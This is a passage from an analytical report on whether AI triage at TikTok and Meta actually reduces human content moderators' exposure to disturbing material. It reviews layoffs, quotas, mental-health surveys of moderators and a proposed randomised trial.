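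The figure may not cover every moderator, because TikTok uses outsourcing firms as well as its own employees, and "staff" could mean either. If it covers only employees, moving a queue of graphic videos to a contractor would lower it, even though people would still be watching the videos. The figure is also an average, so moderators who specialise in violence could see as much of it as ever while their colleagues see almost none.

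The 60% figure covers only graphic videos, not threats, slurs or harassment. Much of the hostile text on TikTok is in comments. TikTok removed over 1.3 billion comments in the third quarter of 2024, nearly nine times the number of videos it removed. Even among videos, the removals left to people fell by no more than about 15% between that quarter and the second quarter of 2025. Software seems to have taken over the graphic material first and left moderators with much of the rest. A TikTok representative similarly told Bloomberg that moderators increasingly work on tasks that are "context-heavy but have lower prevalence".

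### Meta hands reviews to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors for moderation and more on advanced AI. It considers software better suited to some work, including "repetitive reviews of graphic content" and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

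Automating repetitive graphic reviews should lower the share of hostile material in the remaining moderators' queue. But the decisions that Meta reserves for people may be among the most disturbing. Reports to the police, for instance, are likely to involve child abuse or credible threats of violence. A small team that handled only such decisions would see less material in total than today's moderators but could find its daily work more distressing.

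heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by mid-2026 language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on the same report, dates the first half of this shift to 2025. If so, much of the shift happened before Meta announced its plan.

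Whether this leaves each reviewer with less to look at depends on staffing, and Meta's contractors are already losing work as their contracts expire. People familiar with the plans told the *Financial Times* that the main motive was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies this and says the aim is better quality.

As evidence of better quality, Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, and Meta has not given the human error rate alongside them. If reviewers got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models would get 8.7 wrong. The gains probably vary widely between types of content. In early tests on sexual solicitation, Meta's systems found twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes, so the gains elsewhere must have been much smaller.

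The accuracy of automated moderation affects reviewers indirectly, since a wrong removal can lead to an appeal that somebody has to read. Accuracy figures do not measure how much disturbing material reviewers see or how fast they have to work.

Some Meta employees say the cuts have gone too far. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews that the *Guardian* published on November 25, 2026. Staff described "skeleton teams" and software that misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta responded by citing the 13% and 10% figures and pointing out that users can appeal.

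Meta's staff as well as its contractors have lost jobs. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, a network of digital rights groups, says that the 8,000 layoffs Meta announced in May 2026 included people on its integrity teams, which deal with abuse and manipulation. The employees' accounts are good evidence that some teams are understaffed, but weaker evidence about exposure. The complaints are mainly about wrongly removed posts and users who cannot reach anyone, and an understaffed policy team may look at few disturbing posts.

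### Quotas and seconds per item

Moderators already worked fast before this latest round of automation. Gonzalez and Matias collected press reports from 2022 to 2024 in which daily quotas ranged from 100 to 1,000 items, depending on the platform and the content. Moderators on one platform had to review 900 videos a day, with 15 seconds for each. Another expected a decision every 55 seconds, and a dating app allowed 100 seconds per profile.

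These numbers are rough. At the target of 15 seconds each, 900 videos would take less than four hours, so either the shift included much other work or many videos took longer than the target. A decision every 55 seconds comes to about 520 in eight hours, but the reported range for that platform was 500 to 1,000 a shift, and reaching 1,000 would require an average of about 29 seconds per decision.

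Automation could ease this pace if employers lowered quotas as the easy cases disappeared. No platform appears to have published its quotas from before and after automating, so the best evidence on whether employers have lowered them comes from moderators.

Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators in 2025, and all but one said the AI tools they had to use made their jobs harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the software's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that she and her colleagues didn't look at them. Wrong suggestions waste little time if moderators can ignore them, but Kevin, a pseudonymous moderator who reviews African videos for a TikTok contractor, had to correct the mistakes. He put the failure rate at up to 70%. In one video, the software pointed to a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour.

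Michael Nkoko, who used to moderate for a Meta contractor, said the software removed posts for reasons that made no sense to him. When users appealed, the appeals "created more work" because his daily quota stayed the same. Meta told Bloomberg that mistakes were a small portion of the content it removed, but a small portion of hundreds of millions of posts can still be a lot to review.

Moderators also do work that trains the software. Kevin described a video of a fight about which he had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a raised hand came down fast, whether it hit the other person, whether the injury looked serious and whether there was blood. He would have needed to watch only a few seconds to remove the video, but the questions made him study the violence closely. He said that several colleagues often got the same item, which he took as a sign that the company was training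 its AI on their answers. This work increases exposure in a way that a count of removed videos does not measure.

Thirteen interviews are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. The moderators feared for their jobs, which may have biased their view of the tools, and the error rates they gave are personal estimates. The software has also improved since the interviews. TikTok's representative said the company's use of AI to support moderators was at a very early stage and could help their wellbeing, for example by matching their workload to their cultural knowledge.

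TikTok's figures on its moderation mistakes are mixed. TikTok (2025) reported that its automated moderation in the EU was 99.1% accurate in the second half of 2024. A year later, accuracy was 97.6%, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. With about 105 million automated decisions in that half-year, the 2.4% error rate means roughly 2.5 million mistakes, any of which could have led to an appeal. However, the later report included comments for the first time, which may account for some of the difference. Worldwide, the number of videos TikTok reinstated fell from 8.95 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, so the workload from appeals may be shrinking.

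More recent accounts from workers do not settle the matter. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) draws on interviews with 11 people but was written before the mass layoffs of August 2025. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, quotes Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years and remembers "lots of" pornography, along with terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Graphic material still reached moderators, but one person's memories cannot show whether the amount was falling. That would take a survey of the same moderators' quotas and exposure before and after a software change, and nobody appears to have published one.

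### The job cuts in London

TikTok has cut its London moderation team more than once. In October 2024 it told staff by email that proposed redundancies would let it "further leverage advanced technology for greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability". The email, quoted in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024), ended with a link to a wellbeing document.

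A larger round followed in August 2025 and put more than 400 London jobs at risk. TikTok said it was concentrating its operations in fewer locations and investing in AI, and used the 60% figure to argue that the change would protect employees from graphic content. But White reported that it also planned to move some of the jobs elsewhere in Europe or to outside contractors. Moderators who lose their jobs stop seeing graphic videos at work, but few people would call that protecting staff. When a job moves, someone else still has to watch the videos, possibly with lower pay and less support.

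The Communication Workers Union offered a different explanation, saying that TikTok had announced the layoffs a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition and that the timing "stinks of union-busting". The timing supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it. TikTok was also cutting moderators in other countries, including Germany, where about 50 of its nearly 150 moderators threatened to strike. It had also already used the argument about technology in London ten months earlier.

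The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked TikTok how it would protect users after the cuts. Ali Law, the company's policy director for northern Europe, replied on November 7 that the evidence suggested the changes would "speed up and improve the efficacy of moderation" through AI, third parties and specialist teams. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that he did not include the data or the risk assessment behind this claim. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said there was a "real risk" to users' lives and that TikTok had presented no credible data.

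TikTok said this did not accurately reflect the facts and referred to its quarterly statistics, in which over 99% of the violating videos it removed came down before anyone reported them. Those statistics leave out the violating videos that TikTok never found, which were the committee's concern. Law also said in an interview for Sky News' *TikTok boss insists teens safety not at risk from AI moderation* that new systems had to match or exceed the existing process and that TikTok introduced them gradually, with human oversight. As an example of progress, he said newer models could tell a knife in a cooking video from one in a violent attack.

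If that works reliably, fewer cooking videos will reach the review queue, so moderators with a fixed quota will see a higher share of real violence. Onwurah's published criticism was about user safety, so the exchange did not test TikTok's claim that moderators benefit.

TikTok's statistics since the layoffs show no obvious collapse in service to users. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of removed videos that TikTok caught before a user reported them rose from 99.1% to 99.5%, while the share it removed within 24 hours fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. Uploads grew from roughly 27 billion to 42.2 billion over the same period. This growth makes it harder to attribute the slight slowdown to the layoffs, and it helps explain why TikTok wants software to do more of the moderation.

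### The Barcelona layoffs and the lawsuit against Meta

In 2025 Telus International, a Canadian outsourcing firm, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona because Meta had ended its contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). This is the largest single cut to moderation jobs on record, and its official cause was not automation. Telus had moderated content for Meta there since 2018, in languages including Spanish, French, Dutch and Hebrew. The main unions agreed to the redundancy package.

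A smaller union, FIST, did not, and it sued Telus and Meta. In September 2026 it asked a Barcelona court to annul the layoffs and have the workers rehired. FIST says the companies were retaliating against employees who had exercised their rights. More than half of those dismissed had taken legal action over wages that varied with the language they moderated in, and some had brought claims over psychological harm. FIST also rejects the economic justification for the layoffs because Telus still offers services elsewhere in Europe.

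Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the decision was economic and followed from the end of the contract. Meta's lawyer described its relationship with the Telus subsidiary as "purely commercial" and denied that the companies formed a single corporate network. The court has not said when it will rule.

Neither explanation mentions AI, although news coverage often groups the Barcelona layoffs with cuts that companies do attribute to it. In January 2025 Meta also said that its automated scanning had made too many mistakes and that it would focus those systems on severe violations such as drugs and fraud. Scanning less for minor violations would send fewer posts to reviewers, so a company could need fewer moderators even if its software were no better at judging posts.

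The effect on exposure depends on what happened to the work. If Meta sent it to other contractors, their moderators now see what the Barcelona staff used to see. If software took it over or Meta stopped reviewing some of it, fewer moderators see that material. The lawsuit concerns the legality of the dismissals and may never establish which happened.

Companies can also use automation to avoid hiring. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, had about 3,000 moderators for 80 million daily users in 2024, according to Bloomberg. That year, its former finance chief told investors that AI had reduced the need for manual moderation while headcount stayed flat. Roblox's users grew by 41% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, and the company would not tell Bloomberg whether its moderation team had also grown. The messaging platform Discord says it uses language models to support reviewers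 and has not used them to replace any employees.

### The figures that would show a fall in exposure

To show that automation has reduced exposure per worker, a platform would need to count the hostile or disturbing items that people, including contractors, opened, whatever they then decided. The count would have to include appeals, quality checks, training work and repeat viewings. Dividing it by the hours people spent reviewing would give a rate that the platform could track for several years, using the same definitions. The platform would also need to count insults separately from beheadings and show the range between moderators, because a specialist team's exposure could be far above the average.

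The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. These reports showed that X had halved its moderators in the EU since 2023, to 1,486. Social Media Today found in one of TikTok's EU reports that removals had risen 15%, to almost 24.5 million, while the number of human moderators had fallen. Removals per moderator therefore rose by more than 15%, but software makes most removals, so each moderator's workload may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

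TikTok's EU report for the second half of 2025 covers about 112 million pieces of violating content. Software dealt with 93.8% of them without human review, and people reviewed the other 6.9 million or so. Dividing that figure by the number of moderators would give the average number of confirmed violations per moderator. This average would leave out everything moderators watched and allowed, and it would count a rude comment the same as a video of a killing. The report also includes comments for the first time, so its totals are not comparable with those of earlier years.

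Less information is available outside the EU. TikTok's global figure of more than 40,000 staff covered everyone in trust and safety, not only moderators, and by November 2025 Law said only "many thousands". The headline measures in TikTok's quarterly reports, which Kieran Maynard's *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* compiles from 2020 onward, are removals, how many of them came before a user report, how quickly they happened and how many videos TikTok restored.

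In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to keep publishing enforcement data and to share both successes and challenges as AI takes over more areas. The measures it describes concern the software's accuracy, and none covers what its reviewers see. No platform appears to publish figures on exposure per moderator, though TikTok must have some count of graphic videos to calculate its 60% and 76% figures.

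## How moderators' mental health relates to what they see

Platforms do not publish how much disturbing material each moderator sees, so researchers ask moderators and compare the answers with their scores on mental health questionnaires. Studies have had mixed results on whether moderators who see less of this material are healthier, which the case for triage assumes. Two British surveys found more distress among moderators who come across upsetting material every day, but Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours moderators spent viewing such material each day predicted neither PTSD nor depression. None of the studies compared moderators' health before and after a change of software.

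### More distress among moderators exposed every day

For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. Of the 213 who started the online survey, 167 finished it. The main questionnaire, the CORE-10, has ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm. In this sample, 53% scored in the clinical range, and 34.6% had moderate to severe distress.

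An open survey may attract people who feel damaged by their work, so Spence and DeMarco repeated theirs at a single company with about 200 moderators, 160 of whom answered. The respondents were younger than those in the open survey, mostly men and mostly in Asia, and had been in the job for an average of 21 months, compared with 52. A smaller share were unwell, with 24.4% in the moderate-to-severe range. The open survey may have overstated the problem, but the company's moderators also saw distressing material less often, with 28.7% seeing it daily, compared with 40.8%.

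Both surveys grouped moderators by how often they saw upsetting material: daily, weekly to monthly, or less often. In the 2024 survey, the daily group scored 3.35 points higher on the CORE-10 than the group that saw it less than monthly, after adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job. In the single-company survey, the daily group scored about 4.5 points higher than the weekly-to-monthly group and 4.7 points higher than the least exposed group. Secondary trauma followed the same pattern, but general wellbeing did not differ between the groups in either survey.

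The researchers call this a dose-response effect, but the two less exposed groups at the company were almost identical, so distress there seems to jump with daily exposure rather than rise steadily. The survey categories are also too coarse to show much about triage, because a moderator who goes from 200 hostile items a day to 50 is still exposed daily. The results suggest that moderators benefit from whole days or weeks without upsetting material, which rotation between queues could provide, but they do not show whether a smaller daily amount helps. Daily exposure does not make everyone ill, as 16 of the company's 46 daily-exposed moderators had healthy or low distress scores.

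The 2024 survey also asked about working conditions. Moderators who talked to colleagues about difficult material scored 3.8 points lower on the CORE-10, and those who got feedback about how their work helped users scored 3.1 points lower. Those who felt bad about taking breaks scored 3.5 points higher. When the researchers added these three answers to their model, the gap in scores between moderators with daily exposure and those with rare exposure shrank from 3.35 points to 1.07, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

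They concluded that support from colleagues and feedback reduce the harm of exposure. This is plausible, but the model does not test it, because it does not compare the effect of exposure on supported and unsupported moderators. The shrinking gap shows that daily exposure and poor working conditions tended to go together. Bad employers may be responsible for both. Distress may also make people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks, and the researchers mention the second possibility. In that case, the model counts some of the harm of exposure as an effect of withdrawal and guilt, and 1.07 is too low.

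### Hours of distressing content predicted little

Gauthier and colleagues studied two groups, the larger of which was 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines through contractors affiliated with a major technology company. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content, and two thirds of them had reviewed child abuse. On average they reported 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous two weeks. On the questionnaires, 25.9% passed the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% passed the cut-off for probable depression. Physical complaints such as headaches and stomach trouble were at least moderate in 68.7%.

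Daily hours of exposure to distressing content did not significantly predict depression or PTSD. Each additional daily hour was associated with a depression score 0.27 points higher on a 27-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.65) and a PTSD score 0.64 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). The PTSD analysis included only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

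A non-significant result does not rule out an effect. Suppose the association were causal and an employer cut a moderator's exposure to distressing content by four hours a day. The moderator's depression score would fall by about one point on the best estimate, and the interval includes a fall of up to 2.6. The PTSD score would fall by 2.6 points on the best estimate and by as much as 7.6, on a scale where 27.5 is the cut-off. The study therefore makes a large effect of hours on depression unlikely, but it provides much weaker evidence about PTSD.

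Gauthier and colleagues think a narrow range of exposure probably hid the relationship. Most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, perhaps because employers cap it, and two hours was the most common answer in the international group. They argue that within this range, working conditions may matter more than the amount of exposure, and that exposure could have a stronger effect at longer hours. They cannot confirm this from their data because too few moderators spent longer on distressing content.

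### Questionnaire scores and diagnoses

The second group consisted of 19 moderators and 26 comparison workers in the Seattle area. The comparison workers labelled ordinary data or gave technical support, and did not expect to see distressing material. Trained interviewers assessed everyone twice, three months apart.

On the questionnaire, five of the 19 moderators (26.3%) scored above the PTSD cut-off. In the interview, one (5.3%) met the criteria for a current diagnosis. The questionnaire is a screening tool, so it also flags some people whose symptoms have other causes or fall short of the full criteria. The 25.9% in the international group probably overstates PTSD too, but nobody interviewed those moderators, and 19 people are too few to estimate by how much. One case in 19 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 26%.

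Depression scores have a similar problem. Among the comparison workers, who saw almost no distressing content, 30.8% scored above the depression cut-off, compared with 42.1% of the moderators, and the difference was not statistically significant. Something about technology work in those years, or about the people who answer such surveys, seems to produce high scores. Some of the comparison workers also handled frustrated customers, which may have made them a poor baseline.

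The interviews showed larger gaps. Three moderators and no comparison workers had a current mood disorder, which the study reports as a risk 8.22 times higher for moderators. That ratio must depend on a statistical adjustment because the comparison group had no cases, and a single case there would have changed it greatly. Eleven moderators and seven comparison workers had a history of major depression, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on any measure of depression.

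Interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe on average, but part of this gap comes from the method. They rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which meant all 19 moderators but just one comparison worker. The averages show that the other 25 comparison workers were counted as zero. The groups did not differ significantly on the self-report questionnaire, which more of the comparison workers could complete in full.

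### The predictors that held up

Gauthier and colleagues tested other possible causes in the same way as they tested hours. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations symptoms change by, on average, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor. Asterisks mark significant results.

| Predictor | PTSD, international | PTSD, US | Depression, international | Depression, US |
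|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a day of distressing content | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Negative automatic thoughts | 0.67* | 0.39* | 0.74* | 0.72* |
| Perceived stress | 0.27* | 0.37 | 0.46* | 0.55* |
| Avoidant coping | 0.31* | 0.15 | 0.30* | 0.34* |
| Better workplace culture | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.16* | −0.32* |

Negative automatic thoughts are ideas such as "I'm a loser" that come to mind unprompted. Avoidant coping means dealing with stress by denying it, giving up or drinking. The culture score came from 13 statements about whether the employer takes wellbeing seriously. In the international group, moderators with closer social ties also had fewer symptoms, as did those who had told more people about their job.

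The strongest predictor of depression scores, how often someone has thoughts such as "I'm a loser", is also the hardest to interpret. Such thoughts are themselves a symptom of depression, so a high correlation is almost inevitable. Perceived stress is also hard to interpret, because depressed people find ordinary demands harder to cope with.

In the three-month follow-up, negative thoughts and avoidant coping at the start predicted PTSD and depression scores at the end, and initial stress predicted later depression. This evidence is weaker than it might be because the models apparently did not adjust for how ill people were at the start. Someone who is depressed and has depressed thoughts at the start will often still be depressed three months later. The PTSD analysis also had only about two dozen participants, some of them comparison workers.

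*Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* (de Villa, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that personal differences come first. Most of the researchers work for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that employs moderators. They gave job applicants in the Philippines a 75-item questionnaire and later surveyed 336 of those the firm hired. Applicants who tended to ruminate reported more burnout in their first months (a correlation of 0.31) and more secondary traumatic stress (0.23). These links are modest, accounting for about 10% of the variation between people in burnout and 5% in secondary traumatic stress. Many surveys were missing, and they were not missing at random.

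Workplace culture is the predictor in the table that an employer can most directly change. It was related to depression in both groups but not to PTSD, which fits the idea that disturbing material causes trauma symptoms while a bad workplace wears people down more generally. But moderators who are depressed for other reasons might also describe their employer more harshly, so even this link may not be causal.

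### How both results could be true

Hours worked are a crude measure of a moderator's exposure to hostile content. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each item sees 120 items in an hour, but at 15 seconds each, that doubles to 240. An hour of racial slurs also counts the same as an hour of torture videos. Triage can raise the hostile share of a queue without changing shift length, so moderators might report the same hours while seeing far more hostile content.

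*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did find a relationship, using a finer scale. It surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, who rated their exposure on seven levels from rare to several times a day. Each step up was associated with 0.9 more points on the CORE-10. The difference between the lowest and highest levels would be 5.4 points, similar to the gaps in the British surveys. But going from the top level down to once a day would correspond to a drop of only 1.8 points. Two thirds of these moderators were at the top level, which includes both people who see ten disturbing videos a day and people who see 300.

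The statistical models may also hide an effect of exposure. When Gauthier and colleagues tested hours of exposure, they included in the same model how often moderators had unwanted memories of their work and how much the worst one upset them. Intrusive memories are a core symptom of PTSD and an obvious way for exposure to do harm. Controlling for them removes any effect that hours have through those memories, so a model without them might have shown a larger effect.

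The surveys that found a dose effect may err in the other direction, because they relied on moderators to report how often they saw something distressing. The 2024 survey defined this as something "the average person might find upsetting", but a person who is already anxious may notice and remember more of it. Illness would then raise reported exposure, and the surveys would overstate the effect of exposure.

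Interviews also provide evidence that the material itself affects moderators' mental health. *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 11 commercial moderators who had seen child sexual abuse material. According to Gonzalez and Matias's summary, moderators had intrusive images of the abuse, which the sight of children could set off, and some avoided children altogether. A former moderator in Abdelkadir and colleagues' study, who had watched footage of women being raped and killed, stopped taking evening walks and no longer trusted Uber drivers. Quotas or bad management cannot explain why these memories and fears so closely match what the moderators saw. But these accounts do not show how common such symptoms are or how far exposure would have to fall to prevent them.

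Research on other jobs suggests a similar link. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Coenen and van der Molen that links greater exposure to trauma at work with PTSD. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) also draws on evidence from emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers because long-term studies of moderators are scarce. Moderators are unlikely to be immune to an effect found in these occupations, but its size for them is unknown and probably differs between seeing insults and seeing killings.

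### The moderators who leave

A survey of current staff misses anyone who became too ill to continue. If the most heavily exposed moderators are also the most likely to quit, those who remain will be unusually resilient, and exposure will look safer than it is. The study by Gauthier and colleagues and both British surveys concentrated on people still in the job, and none assessed participants before they started the work.

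Abdelkadir and colleagues included 83 former moderators. Among people who had worked on TikTok, those who had left scored 21.1 on the CORE-10, compared with 17.2 for those still there. Moderation may have harmed the people who left, but losing the job may have harmed them too. Former moderators in other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who were unemployed. Time since leaving made no detectable difference, so there was no sign of recovery. However, the researchers recruited from workers' groups, and the former moderators who stay in touch with those groups may be the ones who are still struggling.

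Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, surveyed 311 TaskUs moderators in their first three months and again some months later, but only 131 completed a third survey. Based on the published averages, those 131 had started with a secondary traumatic stress score of 20.2, on a scale from 10 to 50, and the other 180 with about 21.8. This small difference is in the direction one would expect if less healthy moderators were more likely to leave, but the study could not establish why people were missing. Some may have joined too late for a third survey or ignored it.

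### Working conditions at outsourcing firms in Africa

Distress was far worse in Abdelkadir and colleagues' sample than in the British surveys. More than half of the moderators (55%) had at least moderate-to-severe distress, and 27.6% were using drugs or medication to cope. Most worked, or had worked, for contractors of Meta or TikTok, including Teleperformance, Sama and Concentrix. The researchers interviewed 15 of the moderators and concluded that working conditions, as well as the content, contributed to the mental health crisis.

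Many of the moderators had moved abroad for the work, some after reading advertisements for translation or customer service jobs. Their employers had promised long-term work permits that never came. Badru, a pseudonymous TikTok moderator, said his heart fails whenever he sees a police officer, because officers ask for money if he cannot show identification. Without valid papers, moderators could not visit their families. Their pay was too low for them to afford a therapist outside the company.

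All 15 moderators distrusted the company's counsellors and suspected them of telling managers what they said in confidence. Tanisha, another TikTok moderator, calculated that the two therapists on a shift could see at most 42 of more than 200 employees in a day. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, the 31% of moderators who had some concern about confidentiality were markedly more distressed. Moderators in the survey who used their company's wellbeing service had lower secondary trauma, but not lower overall distress.

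Some employers also deny moderators the rest that a shorter queue could give them. Bogale, who moderates for TikTok, described the utilisation rate, the share of time a moderator is active in the system. When he finished his 20 reported videos early, he had to keep his rate up by refreshing an empty queue until the hour ended. Breaks were short, and Nedum, a former TikTok moderator, said the employer blocked YouTube, so moderators could not unwind with football highlights or music. Under this sort of management, software that halves the queue may give moderators little more freedom.

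The survey could not test most of these explanations, because its statistical model did not include pay, permits or surveillance. The evidence for them comes from interviews with people the researchers chose partly because they had written detailed answers. Still, the accounts agree across countries, employers and platforms, and a person without valid papers has an obvious reason to be anxious. Automated triage does not change moderators' pay, permits or surveillance.

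Several moderators wanted more automation. They asked for software to handle the most extreme posts without involving people and to sort the rest by type, so that they would know what was coming. One suggested assigning the worst queues to a few moderators, who would get longer breaks. This would lower most moderators' exposure by concentrating it in a small group.

### The harder cases that triage leaves behind

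TaskUs interviewed 34 of its moderators in the Philippines and the United States and surveyed 166 support staff, such as team leaders and therapists. They agreed that child abuse, torture and killings were severe. They put bullying, harassment and attacks on people's race, religion, gender or sexual orientation in a category the firm calls "moderate-severity", which includes most hostile text.

Ambiguous posts, such as an insult that may be a joke, caused moderators less immediate distress than graphic content. But they were harder to judge, because platforms give vaguer rules for them than for content such as a beheading video. Moderators had to think longer about each case while trying to meet the same production targets, and rushing lowered their accuracy scores. Some preferred graphic content because it was easier to judge. Most felt more overwhelmed by sudden changes of policy or procedure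 than by graphic material.

Triage removes clear cases and leaves people with uncertain ones. It may remove graphic videos but leave ambiguous insults, so moderators' trauma symptoms could improve while their stress and burnout get worse. TaskUs' *how to protect moderators from the effects of less severe content* describes a later book chapter that makes a similar case and adds that vague policies and fragmented workflows can harm health.

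TaskUs has reasons to prefer these findings. It sells moderation, and graphic content is a smaller liability for it if workflow is the bigger problem. The firm also says its moderators reported no significant negative impact from severe material, and it credits its own wellness programme, but moderators may have hesitated to report harm to their employer's researchers. The complaints about targets and changing rules are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the company.

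TaskUs's claims about its resilience training go further than its data. When it published the 18-month follow-up, the firm announced that stable scores were "proving" that such programmes work. Savio and colleagues had no comparison group, so nobody knows how moderators would have done without the training. Secondary traumatic stress stayed roughly level. The paper's abstract says burnout declined, but its figures show the average score, where higher means more burnout, rising from 17.5 to 18.0, with a peak of 18.7 in between. Satisfaction from helping others fell. These changes were all small, and average burnout remained in the low range.

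### Questionnaires made for other people

To find measures that would suit moderators, Gonzalez and Matias went through 1,673 papers, found 143 that tested a questionnaire in a related occupation, and chose 12 measures. The table shows how widely the studies they found had tested some of these measures.

| Questionnaire | Subject | Languages | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maslach Burnout Inventory | Burnout | 23 | 32 |
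| Professional Quality of Life Scale | Burnout, secondary trauma, satisfaction | 5 | 7 |
| Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale | Secondary trauma | 3 | 5 |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | Wellbeing, depression screening | 2 | 4 |
| Trauma and Attachment Belief Scale | Vicarious trauma | 1 | 3 |
| Vicarious Trauma Scale | Vicarious trauma | 6 | 2 |

The low numbers for the WHO-5 cover only workplace studies. The questionnaire is available in more than 30 languages, and Gonzalez and Matias consider it the only one of the 12 measures that researchers have tested across as wide a range of places as moderators live in. But it has just five questions about general wellbeing and none about intrusive memories, so it would miss many of the effects that disturbing material is thought to have.

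The trauma questionnaires also suit moderation work poorly. The Professional Quality of Life Scale, which TaskUs used, includes questions about feelings towards the people one helps, but most moderators never meet those people. The Vicarious Trauma Scale is even less suited to testing triage, because half of its eight questions concern the nature of the job, such as whether it involves distressing material. If software made the queue milder, a moderator's score could fall even if the moderator felt no better. For the 2024 survey, Spence and colleagues wrote their own 17-item trauma scale, which avoids some of these problems but has no established cut-off for illness.

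The CORE-10 is not among the 12 because Gonzalez and Matias left out general measures of depression and anxiety. Abdelkadir and colleagues defend using it in Africa by saying that the longer questionnaire it is drawn from has proved acceptable in Kenya. Researchers disagree about what a normal score is. Spence and DeMarco cite a general population average of 4.7, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. Moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company scored 10.7 on average, more than double the first figure but only 0.8 above the second.

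Gonzalez and Matias strongly discourage comparing countries with questionnaires that nobody has validated for the purpose. Abdelkadir and colleagues do this when they compare their average of 21.9 with the 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company. The 11-point gap is probably too large for language or culture alone to explain. But the two groups also differed in ways unrelated to region. The researchers recruited the African sample through workers' networks, and most of its members had left the job, while the other sample came from one entertainment company where distressing content was often rare. The current TikTok moderators in Africa are a fairer comparison, and they still scored much higher, at 17.2.

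### A trial that would test triage

Gauthier and colleagues call for trials of changes to the work, studies of new exposure limits, and research that follows moderators from their first day until after they leave. To test triage, a platform could combine these by giving teams the new software at different times, in random order. Every team would eventually get it, so no moderator would have to see more hostile messages than they do now.

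The trial would need to separate exposure from workload. It could use four groups, each with either the current system or the new software and either the current quota or a lower one. If health improved only where the quota fell, the benefit would come from the lighter workload, which the employer could have provided without the software. If the new software helped at the same quota, the change in what people saw would be the more likely reason. A lower quota also reduces exposure, so the researchers would need to know exactly what each person saw.

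The review system can record what moderators see far better than they can remember it. It could log every item a person opened, its type and severity, how long it was on the screen and how many hostile items came in a row. Independent reviewers would have to check a small sample of the software's scores, because the new classifier might mislabel the items it passes on.

Interviewers who did not know which group a moderator was in would assess PTSD and depression before the change and perhaps six and twelve months after it. Questionnaires on burnout and stress would help detect any harm from harder cases. The researchers would need to assess new recruits before they saw any content, stay in touch with everyone who left, at home or abroad, and keep the answers from the employer.

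The number of people required is manageable. To detect an average difference of two points on the CORE-10, the trial would need about 200 people in each group, or 800 in all, if scores vary as much as they did in Spence and DeMarco's survey. Assigning whole teams would require more people, because teammates share a manager and tend to have similar scores. Even 1,400 would be fewer than Telus laid off in Barcelona. A trial this size could still miss changes in PTSD diagnoses if only about one moderator in 20 has the condition, so symptom severity would be a more practical main outcome.

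A platform unwilling to randomise could compare moderators working in languages that got the software at different times. Those working in languages without it yet would show how moderators' health was changing for other reasons, such as a war or a round of layoffs. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since platforms usually automate their largest languages first and working conditions differ between sites. It would still be much better than asking moderators once how many hours of distressing content they see in a typical day.

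## Blurring images and rewriting text before a moderator sees them

Triage determines which items reach a moderator. Software can also change the items before they arrive, for example by removing the colour from a photograph, blurring it or rewording an insult. The moderator still has to judge the same number of hostile items, but each one should be less upsetting. Software can similarly soften an angry customer's voice on a phone call.

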